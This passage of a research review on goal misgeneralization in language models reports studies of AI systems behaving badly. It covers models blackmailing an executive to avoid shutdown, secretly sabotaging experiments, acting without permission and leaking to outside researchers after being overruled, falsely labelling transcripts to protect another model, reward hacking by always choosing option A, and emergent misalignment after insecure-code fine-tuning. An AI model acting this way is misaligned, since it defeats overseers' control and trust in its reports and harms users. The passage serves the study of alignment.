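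In one of two less artificial variations, the language the model reasoned in replaced the names. A newer Gemma model learned to answer under label A and refuse under label B when it reasoned in English, and to do the reverse when it reasoned in Chinese. The researchers then rewarded correct answers under label B, without rewarding either language. The share of responses with Chinese reasoning rose from about 40% under each label to 95% under label A and 97% under label B. Accuracy rose from 38% to 87% under label B and fell from 55% to 11% under label A.

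The other variation dropped the labels. Alice answered questions from one standard test and refused those from another, and Bob did the opposite. Training on Bob's test raised accuracy there from 17.2% to 34.3% and lowered it on Alice's from 36.5% to 0%. The researchers point out that the model could still tell the tests apart by their content.

Such policies may also form without anyone planting them. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*, a forum essay, argues that whether they do depends on how easily a model can distinguish its training environments and how much pressure there is to share circuits between them. By this reasoning, explicit labels make conditional policies unusually easy to learn, but a capable model can often tell kinds of task apart without labels.

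### Is refusing a goal?

When Alice refuses under label B, the model fails to do what its trainers want, but it isn't obvious that it is pursuing something else. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires behavior that looks more like an agent with an aim than like a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. A model that gives the same refusal to every question looks at least as much like a fixed mapping. Shah and colleagues' definition requires that the model still be capable of the intended task, and it presumably is, since a few further examples would probably be enough to make it answer.

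A refusal can serve an aim, such as avoiding a certain kind of work. We would have evidence of that aim if a model also avoided the work by other means when it couldn't refuse. Alice can only answer or refuse, so the experiment can't provide this evidence.

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested a harder form of bad behavior. Here, instead of refusing under label B, Alice gives the letter after the correct one, so that B replaces A and A replaces D. After reinforcement learning on label A, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.65 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0.15 under label B. The 0.15 is roughly what one would expect if the model still misjudges 35% of questions under label B. If those errors are spread evenly over the three wrong letters, moving one letter on would give the right answer by accident about 12% of the time.

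To be wrong in this way, the model has to work out the correct answer and then avoid it, which is much closer to goal misgeneralization than a refusal is. But the fine-tuning examples had already taught the model to give shifted answers under label B, so only the reinforcement learning stage meets the condition that training rewards the right behavior. Even this version is therefore an artificial demonstration of how the failure could happen.

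### Maze agents that value colors and shapes

Brown and Young found that their maze agents had preferences nobody had deliberately given them. Each agent learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, in program-generated 8-by-8 mazes. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. Most agents then had a second stage of training with a new goal object. The objects' colors were black, red and blue, and their shapes were crosses, plus signs, diamonds and rings.

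Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added one color and two shapes that no agent had pursued in training, which made 24 possible objects and 276 pairs. For each pair, they ran every agent through 100 mazes and recorded which object it reached first, or that it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training had rewarded each agent only for reaching its own goal object, so its choices between other objects could have been erratic. Instead, a single score for each object described them well. If the scores of two objects are s_A and s_B, the agent chooses A over B with probability

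1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Preferences can be this coherent without being the intended ones. An agent trained to reach red crosses may consistently prefer a blue cross to a red ring, even though its training didn't specify which it should prefer.

The preferences also reflected earlier training. Agents that first learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still favored blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, as with a red diamond followed by a red cross, agents valued red more and crosses much less than agents trained only on a red cross did. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences significantly. Sometimes an agent's reward hardly dropped when training on the second goal began, because that goal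 had a feature the agent already pursued.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten adjustable numbers instead of the agent's 4.8 million. Each number is the value of one of the four colors or six shapes. An object's value is the sum of the values of its color and shape, and the simulated agent is more likely to go to objects with higher values. Training on a goal raises the values of its features until the goal's total value reaches a fixed target.

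If every feature starts at 0, all features learn equally fast, and the target is 1, training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red cross, it already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training then divides the missing 0.5 equally between red and cross.

| Training goals | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red cross only** | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
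| **Red diamond, then red cross** | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **Red cross, then red diamond** | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

This reproduces the main findings. Diamonds keep their value through the second stage, red gains more value, and crosses gain less because red already has some. The values in the second row even imply that an agent will choose a black diamond over a blue cross, although its most recent goal was a cross.

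The real method treats the features differently, estimating how quickly each one gains value and how much training on one affects the others. The estimated strength was 8.9 for crosses and 1.6 for black, which was also the color of the maze walls. The method uses 57 shared settings to describe 298 agents, including 190 that trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

The next table shows how far the predicted choices were from the observed ones, where 0 is a perfect prediction. For the last column, Brown and Young chose the settings using only agents trained in one stage, then predicted the choices of agents trained in two.

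| Method | All agents | One-stage agents used to predict two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| **Ignoring the order of the stages** | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| **Using only the last stage** | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| **Giving every outcome equal probability** | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring everything before the last stage made the predictions considerably worse, so an agent's latest goal alone is a poor guide to its preferences. Ignoring the order of the stages made little difference overall. The order effects are real, but either they explain only a small part of the variation or the method doesn't yet describe them well.

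The agents' ranking of objects seems to come from separate values for color and shape, although their choices look unified because the same ranking works across many mazes. An agent trained on red crosses has not necessarily learned "red cross" as a single concept. When it has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, each object has only one of the two features it was trained on.

It is less clear how separate the parts are. When Brown and Young fitted values directly to each agent's choices, separate values for features gave an error of 0.125, while separate values for whole objects gave 0.092. The second fit used more than twice as many numbers, which explains at least some of the improvement. In the prediction method, they also tried replacing the influence of one feature on another with values for pairs of features. This raised the error from 0.151 to 0.161, but leaving out both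 raised it to 0.177, so the pairs carried some information.

### Training history compared with unity

Latent policy gradients predict which object an agent will choose, which a unity score does not, and they do so without examining the network's internals. This is a large advantage for determining which goal an agent will pursue in a new situation.

But the method needs a list of the features that might matter. Brown and Young had one because they designed the objects, whereas the developers of a general assistant don't know in advance which features of its training tasks it will come to value. The method has been tried only on mazes, with one network design and one training algorithm. Each agent had a single seed, so nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from random differences between training runs. A unity score might help predict those differences.

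Measuring unity might also help researchers determine when the method applies, since the method assumes that an agent assigns the same values to objects in every maze. An agent that pursued red objects in small mazes and blue ones in large mazes would violate this assumption, as would a model that answers under one label and refuses under another. Even maze agents may not always satisfy it, because the goals of the network that Mini and colleagues studied depended on context. Researchers could check for such dependence before trusting a prediction based on one set of values. Neither approach replaces the other, although only the one based on training history has so far predicted goals in many agents.

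### Choosing A

Understanding a task doesn't determine what a model will aim for. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a result that a robustly capable agent must have learned how its environment works, but the result takes the agent's goal as given.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (August 2026) turned grade-school math problems into multiple-choice questions and always made A the correct option, so the reward did not distinguish solving a problem from always choosing A. The researchers used GRPO to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, then tested them on 135 new problems with the correct answers in random positions. Control models trained on the same problems with shuffled options.

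Llama 3.1-8B got 82% of the test problems right after ordinary training. After training on problems where the correct answer was always option A, it got only 31% right and chose A 94% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from about 67% to 26%, and it chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not develop this bias toward A and remained accurate.

Under the mixture model, this difference may arise because a policy that always chooses A earns full reward in training, while a policy that solves the problem loses reward whenever it makes a mistake. A model that solves two thirds of the problems therefore gains much more by switching to always choosing A than a model that solves nearly all of them. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B was fairly accurate and still switched, and the researchers found that size alone did not determine which models were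 susceptible.

Some models still solved problems correctly in their reasoning but then chose the wrong answer. For example, Qwen2.5-3B was asked how much more one box of juice cost than another. It correctly worked out a difference of $2, which was option D, but chose A, which was 3. A program that searched the reasoning for the correct number found it alongside a wrong choice in 19% of this model's responses, while a language model acting as judge put the figure at 66%. These estimates are too far apart to treat either as exact, but both were far higher than for the same model after ordinary training.

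Always choosing A takes no skill, so it resembles a refusal more than the pursuit of a goal. The model's reasoning is correct even when its choice is wrong, which distinguishes this failure from a loss of capability. This also suggests that the model can work out the answer separately from making its choice, so a unified process for one would not guarantee a unified process for the other.

The tendency to choose A also appeared in other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic and similar topics, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after ordinary training. The researchers also asked it to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 attempts when that was option A, and never when it was option B, so the choice depended on the option's position rather than its content. This test used a single prompt,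 and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option in either position.

At first, the most susceptible models seemed to apply one unintended rule, "choose A", to every multiple-choice question. The researchers then trained the models for another 200 steps on math problems with shuffled options. Some recovered on math but still favored A in other subjects, where two of the three Llama 3.2-3B runs chose it on 76% and 72% of the 50 questions. Answering math questions by content and other questions by position is a conditional policy, but nobody had written examples of it.

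## Teaching models reasons rather than examples of good behavior

Safety training can also fail to carry over from one kind of situation to another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models to be harmless using almost entirely conversations without tool use. This had been enough for models that mostly chatted, but Claude 4 sometimes behaved badly as an agent that could read email and take actions.

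Anthropic discovered this in a 2025 study that put models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one version, the model's assigned goal is to serve American interests. It learns that an executive named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle canceled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

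Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this behavior came largely from gaps in the safety training rather than from faulty rewards. They think the model fell back on expectations learned in pre-training, including from science fiction about dangerous AIs. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The equal-sign children similarly used a new procedure where it fit and returned to old habits elsewhere. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the blackmail was a case of goal misgeneralization.

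### Good responses with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on examples of good behavior. They tested models for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They then had Claude write thousands of scenarios resembling these tests, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not misbehave. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its average rate of misbehavior across the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

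They then gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, and removed them before training. The best set of instructions told it to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The resulting responses discussed ethics at greater length, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%.

Another dataset looked much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defenses should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up their approval.

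| Training data | Amount of text | Average misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| **None added** | | 22% |
| **Scenarios like the tests, good responses** | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| **Scenarios like the tests, more ethical reasoning** | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| **Scenarios like the tests, more ethical reasoning, larger set** | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| **Advice on users' dilemmas** | 3 million tokens | 1% |
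| **Advice, without the final rewriting** | | 19% |

Training on the advice dialogues worked as well as training on the larger set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens (words or parts of words). It also led to the best overall score on a broader automated assessment, while training on the test-like scenarios did not improve that score.

In the final rewriting, Claude revised each piece of advice using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and conduct it wants from Claude. The rate was 19% without this step, so giving advice was not enough by itself. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that "the reasons matter more than the actions," but the rewriting could also have improved the advice's judgment and thoroughness. The extra instructions likewise changed which values the responses expressed. Even the responses written without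 those instructions included some reasons. One refuses to commit sabotage because it "would compromise my integrity," so the experiment compares less ethical reasoning with more.

### Principles before demonstrations

The advice dialogues still teach by example. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) adds a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning to explain the principles first. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents about its specification, which sets out how it should behave and why. Fine-tuning then uses example conversations.

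Li and colleagues illustrate the method with example conversations that express cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One set of documents attributes these preferences to a concern for affordability, and another to a fondness for American culture. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents came to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

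This is the CoinRun problem with an attempted solution. The examples fit two goals equally well, and the documents indicate which one the trainers mean. But documents about affordability might make a model favor cheap things even if it never trains on cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, therefore repeated the experiment on six models and calculated

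interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T measures how strongly a model expresses the value. The result is positive if the documents have a larger effect when cheese training follows. For Llama it was +0.16 for the American value and −0.04 for affordability, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the 12 combinations of model and value, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five showed no significant effect. Each combination had only one training run, so differences between seeds may explain some of the variation.

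The method has a larger and more reproducible effect on harmful behavior. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They then tested two Qwen models as email agents that could take harmful actions to avoid replacement. The example conversations were simple exchanges without tools.

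| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| **None added** | 68% | 54% |
| **Example conversations with written reasoning** | 48% | 14% |
| **Documents, then the same conversations** | 5% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B themselves, the rate was 44% with the conversations alone and 6% when they added the documents. However, the documents may mainly reduce the number of example conversations needed. Qwen3-32B's rate approached zero without any documents when it was trained on up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning.

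Li and colleagues also compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many detailed subrules. The second and third were equally long, and all three had the same amount of training text. Both longer versions reduced harmful behavior more than the bare rules did. They differed more from each other in how often the models twisted a safety rule to justify causing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this at a rate of 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explanations helped most with this error, but detailed subrules helped too, so explaining the reasons was not the only way to improve behavior.

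Other developers are pursuing the idea. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and said it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. A Google DeepMind team had already adapted both methods to Gemini 3 Flash, as described in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026). Training on example conversations improved results on all four safety tests, and training on documents improved them on most. The team also spent weeks without getting positive results from document training, which often damaged the model's abilities.

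### Did the models learn a unified concept?

A model that learns from advice about power grids and then refuses to blackmail Kyle may have a unified concept of good conduct that it applies in both cases. None of these experiments tested for a shared mechanism inside the models, so the evidence is behavioral, and several simpler explanations could account for the behavior.

Variety alone might improve generalization. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to chat training led to somewhat faster improvement on the tests. But the responses with more ethical reasoning and those with less came from the same scenarios, so a wider range of situations can't explain the difference between 3% and 15%. Variety could help explain why the advice dialogues needed so little text, because they covered many parts of the constitution while the test-like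 scenarios followed a common pattern.

Explanations also tend to make responses longer. Kutasov and colleagues cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each and got similar results, which controls for the number of examples but not their length. The total amount of text can't explain the results, since 3 million tokens of advice worked better than 30 million tokens of test-like scenarios. Li and colleagues' comparison of specifications is the best control because it held the amount of text constant.

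Without such a control, a result can be hard to interpret. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught Llama 3.1 8B compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their test after training on documents, compared with 40% after training on question-and-answer examples. But the documents provided 5.12 million tokens of relevant text, while the examples provided 0.19 million. The advantage also disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

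Perhaps the models learned a new description of themselves. A model could refuse to blackmail anyone because it learned that Claude wouldn't, without learning why. The experiment with other names suggests that identity matters. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehavior by training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, intended to change what the model expected of AIs other than Claude. Training can therefore reduce misbehavior without describing Claude, but the stories may still have taught the model how AIs in general behave.

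The specification that only listed rules is a partial control, since it also described how the model should behave but worked less well than the version with explanations. However, the explanations gave the model motives as well as reasons, so they also made the description more detailed. The order of training doesn't settle the question either. In a forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers explained that models are normally trained on the documents before they learn which assistant they are, but that the email-agent tests used models that already had an identity. A stricter experiment would use documents that argue for the principles without attributing them to any AI.

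The models might also have recognized the test. Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have seen it in pre-training, but they could still have suspected that they were being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) cites an experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of such suspicions. Its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the test, so this experiment is weak evidence about models that learned from advice or documents. Repeating it on those models would address the question.

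OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) raises another possibility, that documents about AI safety simply make the subject more prominent to the model. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing good actions and another on the same number about AIs choosing bad ones, with the AIs' reasons included in both sets. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the two models differed in the expected direction. On most chat tests they scored about the same, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. If the first model had learned good principles from its documents, the second should have behaved worse. The model trained on good examples did behave better on the blackmail test, but averaged over the tests of agents, neither model differed significantly from the one trained without the documents.

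### What later training can undo

To test how firmly documents establish a goal, Baines and colleagues invented a shipping business in which an AI assigns crews to voyages. The AI could either follow a charter that shares the work among qualified crews or pick the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both goals led to the same choice. When the goals later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

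They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the AI chose the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change. In conversation it still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels largely corrected the agent's goal, while here a similar share of examples overrode a goal the trainers had tried to instill. Both results suggest that a few examples in which two goals conflict can matter more than a great deal of training that is consistent with both.

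Documents gave more protection in the email-agent tests. When 2% of the conversations given to Qwen2.5-32B contradicted the specification, its rate of harmful behavior rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents. When 20% of the conversations contradicted the specification, the model trained on documents reached 67%, about the rate before any of this training.

A model with a unified concept should also follow parts of it that nobody has demonstrated. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that required only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two in 19% of cases with this fine-tuning alone, and in 53% when it was also trained on documents about all seven. For Gemma 3 27B, the documents raised the rate only from 26% to 37%. Both gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without working through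 examples.

The researchers found something similar with "Python 4," a programming language they invented. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on documents about the language and then on programs that used four of its rules. The model's use of those rules rose from 76% to 91%, while its use of four others that never appeared in the programs fell from 75% to 50%. It often used workarounds to solve problems that called for those other rules.

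These tests are demanding as tests of memory for rules, but weaker as tests of teaching reasons. The charter's last tiebreaker favors the crew with the lower registry rank, and a model couldn't work that out from an understanding of fairness. By contrast, a model that understands why blackmail is wrong has a better chance of working out that it shouldn't frame someone for a crime.

Results also differ on whether the effects survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on constitutional documents kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI found that the effect of its documents mostly faded after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, which included no safety training. The harmlessness training rewarded behavior that fit the principles, while the rewards for reasoning tasks were largely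 unrelated to them, which may explain the difference. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that training on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable changed what models said about it, but didn't prevent broad misbehavior once the models learned to hack rewards.

### Principles and demonstrations together

Anthropic's impression is that teaching principles can work better than giving demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best. Li and colleagues' results support the second point, since documents alone and conversations alone both did much worse than the combination on the email-agent tests.

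In the classroom experiments on the equal sign, second graders taught only the concept did better than those who also learned a procedure. One reason this result differs from those of Anthropic and Li and colleagues is that they added one kind of training to the other. The second graders had a fixed amount of instruction, so learning a procedure took time away from the concept.

Children also seem to need less help than models to turn a concept into action, since most of the fourth and fifth graders taught the concept devised a correct method themselves. A model can learn to state a principle well before it follows it. Google DeepMind's early models recalled the desired traits better after training on documents, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked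 what "you" think. Demonstrations may connect the principle to the model's own behavior.

Anthropic's best demonstrations also include reasons, so they are closer to the perimeter lesson that explained each step of the formula than to a procedure taught without explanation. Combining demonstrations with reasons also fits the broader classroom finding that procedural and conceptual knowledge help each other grow.

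Demonstrations without enough context can teach a model to overuse a behavior. Google DeepMind trained a model on examples in which it asked for clarification of vague requests. The model then asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?" Gopher had done much the same when given 6 + 2. Each example was reasonable, but the set included too few cases where asking was unnecessary.

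But explanations may not be essential. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved results on dozens of tests, including some outside the areas used in training. Comparing this approach with teaching reasons, using the same model, scenarios and amount of training, would help determine how much the reasons add.

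### Beyond the blackmail test

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios. In situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, the first model Anthropic trained with the newer methods. This is evidence for those methods, although the two models also differ in other ways.

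Lynch and colleagues searched for new failures in Opus 4.5, later Claude models and models from other developers. In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Five Claude models never did so in 100 runs, but in 39 of those runs they blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Several models from other developers did the same about as often.

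In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 became convinced that its company had published a misleading safety result. Its managers reviewed the matter and told it to stop, and the system blocked its email to outside auditors. Claude then gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies.

In the most controlled experiment, models were asked to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction, such as one to help run a surveillance system. The label depended only on whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, so the correct one was "noncompliant." When the prompt said that developers would train against the behavior in noncompliant transcripts, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the prompt said that they would train against the behavior in compliant transcripts instead, the rate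 fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%.

A stricter definition of compliance reduced Mythos Preview's errors to 6.7%, mainly because the model then often declined to give a label. When Lynch and colleagues kept the original definition but made declining an official option, Claude models still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of attempts. Models from other developers made far fewer such errors in the original version. However, the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, so these rates are a poor basis for ranking developers.

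The researchers also adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, and they did not compare otherwise identical models with and without training on reasons. The results therefore can't show whether that training reduced these failures, made some of them more likely or had no effect. They do show that a model with a perfect score on the blackmail test can still take other kinds of unauthorized action. In several of the labeling transcripts, the model recognized that the other model had refused, explained why it thought the refusal was right, and gave a false label to protect it. The model applied its moral reasoning to a new situation, and it was also willing to act on that reasoning against its instructions.

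## Unified concepts that are not the intended ones

Models that give false labels to protect another model are a problem for the hypothesis that unified concepts keep a model on the intended goal. A model can learn one coherent but wrong concept and apply it everywhere, as the CoinRun agent perhaps did. Fragmentation would then be safer, because a wrong lesson would affect only the kind of input the model learned it from.

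Most of the evidence on this point comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, found the effect by accident and reported it in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and receives code with a security flaw. None of the examples labeled the code as insecure.

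The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But when a user complained about a husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze, and when asked for a wish, it said it wished it could kill humans who were dangerous to it. It gave such answers 20% of the time on selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without this training almost never gave them. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed the effect only when asked for code.

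Three comparisons narrowed down the cause of the broad misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. One dataset paired the same requests with secure code. Another kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on security. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. The third comparison used models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These models gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model, which still refused to provide a recipe for napalm.

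Emergent misalignment fits the definition of goal misgeneralization only loosely, because the training examples showed harmful behavior and so, in the ordinary sense, training did not reward the right thing. But if the trainers wanted a model that writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before, every example is correct, and "write insecure code" and "act harmfully" fit the examples equally well. The answers about husbands and wishes suggest that the model learned something closer to "act harmfully".

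### Why a general solution may be easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, offers an explanation by comparing a general solution, in which the model is broadly misaligned, with a narrow one confined to the training task. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), measures of efficiency and stability showed that training reaches the general solution much more easily. A similar bias in training may be why the modular-addition networks replaced thousands of memorized answers with one circular mechanism.

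*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, gives more evidence that the general solution is easy to reach. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields besides coding, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers from any field made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

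Reinforcement learning also made o3-mini, a reasoning model, broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify," perhaps because the model already represents it.

They looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many components, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million components, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these, which they called the "toxic persona," was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

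*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Strengthening individual components produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text linked to these components and found recurring stories about villains and domination. So the concept may already exist before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning may mainly make it more active.

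Changing one component affects answers on many subjects, which is the best evidence that emergent misalignment involves a unified concept. However, ten components had this kind of influence, and each fine-tuned model does not necessarily rely on a component just because it can produce harmful answers on every subject.

Zhang and colleagues searched directly for a narrower solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using several learning schedules, which control how the size of training updates changes over time. They looked for a run that had learned the financial examples better than another run but also behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest such advantage was about 17 points on a 100-point scale with 24 test questions, but about 2 to 4 points with 200 or more, so most of the larger figure was probably noise. Runs that learned the bad advice better generally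 behaved worse on unrelated questions.

The search was limited because the researchers changed only the schedule, and all the runs may have ended at the same solution. Nothing in the training data discouraged the general solution. There may well be a narrow solution that training reaches only when the data also include examples of good behavior in other situations.

### A new concept or the loss of an old one

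Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away earlier alignment training and brings back the pre-trained model's behavior, rather than teaching the model anything new. Giordani compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pre-trained model, the version trained to be a helpful assistant, and that assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. The pre-trained and insecure-code versions gave similarly high probabilities to the answer about killing dangerous humans, while the assistant gave it a much lower one. After "I wish I could," the assistant's most likely continuations were words like "help," while those of the other two included "control" and "erase."

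If fine-tuning only restored earlier behavior, the pre-trained and misaligned models should do badly on the same questions. Zhang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the models' scores, averaging about 0.3 on the two larger sets of questions. Pre-trained models follow instructions poorly, which makes this comparison less reliable. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. It initially gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas, but fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version. The loss of safety training can't explain that result, although this version may have lost some of its training to be helpful.

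One result does favor erosion. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers from an online chemistry forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each question. Both produced broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers produced more. Popular chemistry answers are unlikely to teach a model to be malicious, so some of the effect probably comes from disturbing what the model had learned before.

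Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, also doubt that the models adopt a coherent bad character. They asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most models gave many different answers and often failed to name themselves or their developer. Most could also no longer tell their own summaries of news articles from another model's. Training on randomly labeled summaries made the misalignment worse. They conclude that fine-tuning destabilizes the assistant's character without replacing it with another.

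A model can be confused about its name and still have a consistent tendency to do harm. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave mostly consistent and correct answers about its identity, unless researchers asked it to format its reply as a Python string. Recovery also didn't require restoring a sense of identity. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on unpopular artistic tastes also causes emergent misalignment, and further training on correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions reduced it about as well as training the model to recognize its own summaries. Each lowered average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08.

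### Where the harm appears

If a model had a single concept of harm that it applied everywhere, its behavior should worsen by similar amounts on very different questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it doesn't. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how far each was from the fine-tuning data inside the original model:

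distance = 1 − cos(activity on the prompt, average activity on the training prompts)

The cosine is 1 when the two patterns of activity point in the same direction, so similar prompts have a distance near 0. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73.

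That figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any single prompt. The researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues instead predicted scores on individual questions from the model's activity before fine-tuning. They explained 20% to 50% of the variation, whether they used activity from the pre-trained model or from the assistant.

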